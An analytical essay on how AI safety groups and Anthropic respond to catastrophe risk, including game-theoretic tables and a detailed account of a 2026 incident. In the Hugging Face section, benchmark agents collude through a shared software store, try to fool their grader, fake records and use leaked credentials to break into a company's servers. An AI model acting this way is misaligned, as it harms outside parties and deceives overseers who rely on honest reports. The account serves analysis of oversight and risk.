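A cynic could explain all this more simply by saying that Anthropic states the danger but acts on it only when it has little to lose by doing so. To see what would count against that explanation, suppose two companies lead the field, and each can race or slow down. The table uses invented figures to show how a careful company might estimate the risk of catastrophe.

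| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company races | 20% | 16% |
| Careful company slows down | 21% | 10% |

If the rival races, the careful company slightly raises the risk by slowing down, because the less careful rival takes the lead. If the rival slows down, the careful company can cut the risk from 16% to 10% by doing the same. A company that cared only about the risk would therefore do whatever its rival did, while one that cared only about winning would race in both cases.

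Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' situation to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The comparison fits companies that mainly want to win. Companies that mainly fear a catastrophe face an easier problem, because they would keep an agreement to slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same.

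Anthropic's conduct while its rivals race can't show which kind of company it is. Neither kind would be likely to wait the full 60 to 90 days alone, so an observer learns little from the choice of 14 days. The same goes for the decision in February. Critics who think Anthropic speeds up its rivals could reasonably replace the 21% with 18%, and a company that accepted their figure and cared about the risk would slow down without waiting for anyone. The cynic and Anthropic's defenders therefore disagree partly about what a lone slowdown would do, which depends on the industry rather than on anyone's sincerity.

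The six-week delay is more informative. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be nearly half of a three-month lead. He says that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. A company that cared only about winning would be less likely to do this, though it too would want to protect a valuable model from theft. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the training would have been ready to start in November.

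Anthropic's conduct once its rivals have agreed to slow down, and it can check that they have, would best distinguish the two kinds of company. In June, Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would need several leading companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify one another (Quartz, 2026). MIRI's draft treaty is at least as strict about verification, so these conditions are not merely an excuse, though a company that never meant to slow down might set conditions it expected nobody to meet.

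Nothing so far meets them. In July, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among more than 1,200 employees of AI companies who signed a letter asking the American government to help build the means of slowing down (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training later that summer, and some people in the industry credited the letter (Fortune, 2026). But both companies had also just had incidents, and one commentator hoped that next time they would pause before they lost control of anything.

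### Money and reputation

Even an agreed slowdown would be hard to interpret if Anthropic were ahead when the slowdown began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader can gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in place, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage. Keeping to the agreement after falling behind would be stronger evidence of what Anthropic believes.

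The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include both Nate Soares of MIRI and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can't all be objecting to the same danger.

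Constantin reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) that the organisers also said Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and has lobbied to weaken safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, warned of a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He is describing people who may sincerely fear AI and still be wrong about their own role, a possibility the cynic's account leaves out.

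An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. Amodei's proposals later that month partly answer the charge about lobbying. He wants any federal law to leave the states mostly free to pass stricter ones, and he doesn't want compliance with it to shield companies from liability for harm. Few companies that only wanted weak rules would ask for this in public. Once Congress is considering such a bill, outsiders can check whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same things.

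The Race to the Top also makes Anthropic's sincerity harder to judge. Amodei wants safety to attract staff and customers so that even companies that don't care about it will copy good practices. If he succeeds, careful conduct will be profitable, and a company with no fear of AI would behave the same way. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the six-week delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect this much restraint to cost them a great deal.

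Money and status also make it hard to infer what employees believe from their decision to stay. They may hold valuable shares, they work on some of the most capable systems in the world, and ministers listen to them. An employee would stay whether they accepted Amodei's argument or merely found it convenient.

One small test will come in January. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay to its next model if it isn't satisfied by then with its progress on safety and security. If it extends the delay while its rivals release new models, it will give up more of its lead with no agreement to protect it. If training starts on time, either the work went well or the company lowered its standard, and outsiders will have to rely on the evaluators inside Anthropic to find out which.

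## Where the groups really disagree

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four main ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by AI. Scientists may never make AI powerful enough to be a threat (a "technical plateau"), or humanity may ban such AI (a "cultural plateau"). If powerful AI does arrive, its goals may give it no reason to destroy people ("alignment"). Failing that, people may reliably detect and disable any AI with dangerous goals ("oversight").

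The paper treats these stories as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough to prevent disaster. The chance of disaster is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If there were four equally good layers, each would have to work about 68% of the time after all the earlier ones had failed to bring the chance of disaster down to 1%. Cappelen and colleagues think no one can reasonably be confident enough in these stories to rule out a significant risk.

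| Survival story | A main difficulty, according to Cappelen and colleagues | Work that bets on it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Money, talent and recent progress all point towards more powerful AI | None of these groups' |
| Cultural plateau | Developers are racing, and the whole world would have to agree to stop | MIRI's campaign for a halt |
| Alignment | AI and people will compete for resources and control | LawZero's predictor; ARC's plan to use explanations in training |
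| Oversight | Safeguards must work almost perfectly for thousands of years | ARC's anomaly detection; LawZero's predictor as a guardrail |

MIRI is betting on two stories in turn, first a ban and then alignment. It wants the ban to last until somebody has solved alignment, whereas Cappelen and colleagues have in mind a ban that lasts for thousands of years.

LawZero's bet fits the alignment story better than it may seem, because that story only requires AI to have no reason to destroy people. An AI with no goals would qualify, even if it didn't share human values. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last, because if a company built an AI that ignored people and left for outer space, its engineers would go back to work on one they could use. Similarly, a harmless predictor doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous agent. Bengio accepts this, which is partly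 why he also campaigns for limits on AI.

The table is a better guide to the groups' work than to their beliefs. MIRI is pursuing a ban that its chief executive thought very unlikely to succeed, and Christiano leads a project that he gives a 10% chance of success. They also differ little on how soon the danger might come. In 2025 MIRI was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. In November 2026 Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. They disagree more about whether people can align such a system, how long the world could stop AI development, and what the incidents of 2026 showed.

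### Whether people now alive can align a superintelligence

MIRI thinks people are very unlikely to manage this in time, and its leaders would rather make people more intelligent first. Christiano wrote in mid-2026 that existing methods would probably keep working until AI was broadly superhuman. Bengio thinks those methods create the problem, and that a different training objective would avoid the worst of it.

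Christiano sounded more pessimistic by November. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can.

This doesn't strictly contradict what Christiano wrote earlier. Two independent approaches with a 45% chance each would give a 70% chance that at least one worked. But he also thinks that many current methods would fail for the same reasons, so the real figure should be lower. He may have been talking about a more capable system in November, or he may have moved somewhat closer to MIRI's view.

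MIRI, Christiano and LawZero all lack strong evidence for their positions. MIRI's evidence is that its own research failed, which shows little about approaches it didn't try. Christiano's is limited to methods that work tolerably on today's models. LawZero's is a theorem about a system it has not yet trained.

Much depends on how much time passes between AI about as capable as people and far more capable AI. If that takes three years, researchers can use the near-human AI for alignment work. In the discussion of *The Problem*, the critic who objected to MIRI's account of a quick jump to far more capable AI thought that MIRI's overall case depended on it. This critic would have objected less if MIRI had claimed only that AI seems extremely dangerous and that survival is uncertain.

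Christiano has some hope for this but doesn't trust it much. He expects any extra time to be chaotic, with people too busy dealing with immediate threats to take on ambitious projects. The AI systems of that period may also produce research that looks good but isn't. As with the video of the diamond in the vault, the people judging an AI's proposal for aligning its successor may be unable to tell a sound plan from one that only appears sound. MIRI similarly argued that too few experts can recognise a fatal proposal. So the dispute is now partly about whether people can check an AI's work on alignment, which may be easier than doing the work themselves.

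MIRI thinks nobody could settle this without building a superintelligence, but some results would still be evidence for one side or the other. If a theory of how training shapes goals kept correctly predicting new kinds of misbehaviour as models grew much more capable, MIRI's pessimism would be harder to defend. Christiano's optimism about existing methods would be harder to defend if every such theory failed within one or two generations of models. To test LawZero's claim, researchers must first train its predictor at a useful size and see whether it predicts well.

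### How long the world could stop

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least thirty years, and MIRI still wants a halt that could last for decades. Christiano expects even a great effort to produce a delay of months or years. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even if governments had dramatic evidence of severe risk.

These views are closer than they look, because MIRI is describing what the world needs, while Christiano is describing what he expects to happen. He added that he wasn't judging whether a longer delay was worth preparing for. MIRI also thinks a long halt is unlikely. They disagree more about how valuable a short halt would be.

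Suppose a halt lasting decades has a 5% chance of happening and would certainly give researchers enough time to solve alignment. A two-year delay has a 40% chance of happening but might be too short. If researchers have a 30% chance of solving alignment in two years, campaigning for the delay offers a 12% chance of safety and is the better choice. If they have a 2% chance, it offers only 0.8%, and campaigning for the long halt is better. The two are equally good when the researchers' chance is 12.5%. How long a halt a group thinks it should ask for therefore depends heavily on how hard it thinks alignment is, and groups disagree about the halt partly because they disagree about alignment.

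Christiano now wants a pause too, for a different reason. He told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while an American company was still developing it. The company could then no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its models going wrong. A company with excellent security and no idea how to align its models would meet Christiano's condition but not MIRI's. Mowshowitz understood Christiano to want the pause to last until alignment was ready as well, which would bring Christiano closer to MIRI.

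#### The political record of 2026

Cappelen and colleagues think a ban faces three main obstacles: people don't agree that AI threatens their existence, the rewards for building it are tempting, and each developer expects the others to carry on if it stops. They quote Amodei, who said in 2024 that there was no emergency yet: "We just have a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

Far more people believed in the danger by the end of 2026. One sign was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees signed in July. The agents' attack on Hugging Face also led to questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill by Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence", according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training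 systems.

Most of these measures would let the race continue. The employees asked for the means to slow down, which a government could build and never use. Two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with models that had escaped their guardrails, but it would still let companies build ever more capable models between such emergencies. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Senator Mark Warner, who wanted guardrails but also said that "America does need to win the AI race". Sanders's bill comes closest to what MIRI wants, but an American ban alone would last only until Chinese companies caught up, which MIRI's governance team expects to take about six months.

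A longer halt therefore depends on China. Beijing set out its demands on AI before a summit with the United States (Kahn, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

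Talks like these are weak evidence of whether the two governments are moving toward a halt or plan to keep racing and only want to avoid an accident, because they would probably begin with such talks in either case. An agreement to let each country's inspectors into the other's data centres would be much stronger evidence that they intend to halt, because a government that meant to cheat would be reluctant to sign it.

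#### Countries that refuse to join

Critics of a halt often object that some country would refuse to join and keep developing AI. MIRI replies that members could respond with the draft treaty's chip controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks. It says they would probably have a couple of years to do so before that country caught up.

This answer works fairly well for a small country without nuclear weapons, but less well as researchers find ways to train models with fewer chips. It hardly works if the country outside the halt is China or the United States, since few governments would bomb a nuclear power's data centres. The length of any halt would therefore depend mainly on those two countries and on how quickly the number of chips needed for training falls, both of which observers can track.

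Past accidents give some hope for a halt. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that the accident at Three Mile Island greatly affected the construction of American nuclear reactors although it injured nobody. They doubt that such lessons last a thousand years, but MIRI would be satisfied with a few decades, which is about how long the effect of Three Mile Island lasted. However, other countries kept building reactors. This did the United States no great harm, but a halt on superintelligence fails if a single country continues to work on it.

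### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company while OpenAI was testing how well they could break into software. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

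In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages in a software store they all used. On 8 July one of them started a message board there, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag without breaking into anything.

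The agents didn't submit the unearned flag because they expected the grader to read the record of each agent's actions and reject it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the simple cheat would have worked. Hundreds of agents instead spent days looking for a way to deceive the grader. One of them acted as an organiser and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would produce information for the others.

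On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details online. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn how the grader worked. The next day they got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those already active on the board. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Most of the activity stopped on 12 July, when many of the runs ended, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents a day later.

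The agents also faked entries in about 7% of the records of their work that METR examined, all of them small tests. In every case METR saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated grader, not the staff, and the agents did not seem to try to disguise their written reasoning.

METR's account has gaps. Its investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they covered. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) reports that a later group took over part of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. No law required OpenAI to publish this much detail, as the technology newsletter Platformer points out, and outsiders know as much as they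 do largely because the company let them look.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes a similar incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as another message board. They made an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. Moody still objects to the word "rogue", which he thinks makes software sound like a person and hides more important issues.

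### Rival readings

Yudkowsky and colleagues stressed how much the agents had behaved like a society, with debates, leaders and members who sacrificed themselves. They also complained that OpenAI took until the end of July to admit even part of what had happened. Soares wrote a New York Times editorial about the incident, and the newsletter Against Moloch recommended it to readers who wanted to know why the incident was a big deal. MIRI sees the incident as the kind of thing its theory has long predicted.

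Christiano interprets the attack as reward-seeking, and Bengio attributes it to training by imitation and reward. All three expected agents to misbehave in roughly this way, so the attack is weak evidence about which of them is right, though some of its details are stronger evidence.

The agents were trying to pass a test. METR found that they focused more on how the grader worked than on stealing answers, and it reported no long-term goals. This fits Christiano's reward-seekers better than his schemers. It is also compatible with MIRI's view, because MIRI predicts that goals will be wrong but not which wrong goals will come first.

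The agents that ruined their own tasks fit less well, since an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* that this selflessness was the most frightening part and made him much more worried that people would lose a conflict with machines. But the behavior has more ordinary explanations. Agents that recruited others for these experiments often picked ones with little budget left, some of which had also already seen the forbidden flag and so expected to fail whatever they did. And Patel reports that OpenAI had been training the model to work with other agents and to persist when a task seemed impossible. On that account, the agents were doing what their training had rewarded, but on a large scale and in a setting where nobody wanted it.

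If so, the attack gives some support to people who think training shapes models in regular ways. Developers could have guessed that a model trained to be persistent and cooperative would behave like this when given an impossible task and a way to reach its copies. It is less comforting that, as far as outsiders know, nobody at OpenAI did.

The evidence on oversight is also mixed. OpenAI failed to notice the full extent of the agents' contact for weeks, a poor record for a company running the tests itself. But the agents left their reasoning visible, people found out, and the damage was small. Those who expect AI to fail gradually can call this a useful warning. MIRI can say that the systems to worry about are those that can hide. One of the investigators took a position between these on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

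Researchers could test Bengio's reading more directly once LawZero has a working predictor. They could build an agent on it, give the agent the same impossible tasks and let it communicate with its copies. If it reported that the tasks were impossible and stopped, while an agent of similar ability trained in the usual way looked for a way to cheat, that would be good evidence that the training objective matters as much as he thinks. If both cheated, he would have to explain why the different objective hadn't prevented it.

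### Whether anyone changed course

MIRI has asked for a ban on superintelligence both before and since the attack, though it now has better examples. In June 2026, just before the attack, it was telling supporters about Bourgon's trip to Yale for a debate on such a ban. Bengio campaigned harder in the autumn but did not change LawZero's design.

Christiano changed more. He joined OpenAI's board, and by November he was calling for a pause. The attack may not be the main reason. When Patel asked for his assessment, Christiano began with how soon very powerful AI might arrive, which he had been thinking about especially in the previous few weeks. ARC's research plan stayed the same.

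There is nothing wrong with a group continuing its plan after an event it predicted. But three groups took encouragement from the same event to continue with three different plans, so it gives none of them much of an argument against the others.

Governments didn't change course much either, which Cappelen and colleagues' account of accidents helps to explain. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. AI clearly caused the Hugging Face attack, but the attack injured nobody, and OpenAI could name several things to fix, such as the impossible tasks and the shared software store. Cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them, so even a much worse AI accident might not lead to a ban. A severe enough accident would probably persuade everyone,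 but it might also kill most people.

### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Some of his co-founders came from the institute's alignment team and others from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how networks learn. Within weeks, Resolution had one of the largest grants in the field. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the funder promised $108 million and will add $52 million depending on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The full sum is about 22 times what MIRI expected to spend in 2020, though it may have to last several years.

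Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July. The agents were attacking Hugging Face that week, but the public did not yet know, so the grant wasn't a response to the attack.

Resolution begins from almost the same premise as MIRI, but it is hiring mathematicians rather than joining the campaign for a halt. One heading in its launch statement is "Alignment is not on track", although Resolution is more cautious in the text and calls this unclear. It thinks that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that the AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone good reason for confidence before the companies build it.

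Its founders think theory can now move faster because AI can do part of it. They cite a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, which AI helped disprove. They also think theory makes AI's work easier to check, since a proof can rule out false progress that an experiment would miss. But choosing which theorem to prove takes judgement that current models lack, and mistakes of judgement are hard to catch. The founders are not confident that automated research will succeed in time.

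The founders also want the researchers in one place. If superintelligence were three years away, groups that shared ideas every six months would have only about six exchanges before it arrived.

Resolution's list of promising subjects includes agent foundations (MIRI's old subject), heuristic arguments (ARC's present one) and scientist AI (LawZero's). This is the division of labour Kitcher described, except that a single employer plans it. Resolution can support all three without contradicting itself because it doesn't have to believe that any of them will probably work. It says it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone.

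MIRI and Resolution therefore do nearly opposite work despite holding much the same view of the danger. MIRI gave up most of its research because it thought the research was too slow and governments might listen. Resolution thinks AI has made the work fast enough to be worth another attempt. These are judgements about what is feasible, and they belong in the protective belt, where a group can revise them without changing its more basic beliefs. The same is true of the dispute over how long a halt could last, and of Christiano's decision to spend his time on a method he expects to fail.

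No amount of money or time would resolve the dispute between MIRI and Bengio over whether a highly capable system must have goals, because they disagree about what intelligence is like. MIRI's doubt about human ability is an intermediate case. It began as a judgement of feasibility, but it now determines which plans MIRI will accept.

Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few ideas. Their second reason was that "We might need to yell". They plan to look for proof that alignment is hard as well as for ways to achieve it, and they think it is easier to speak out loudly about bad news from outside. If they find only obstacles, they may end up making much the same case as MIRI without having changed their minds about the danger.
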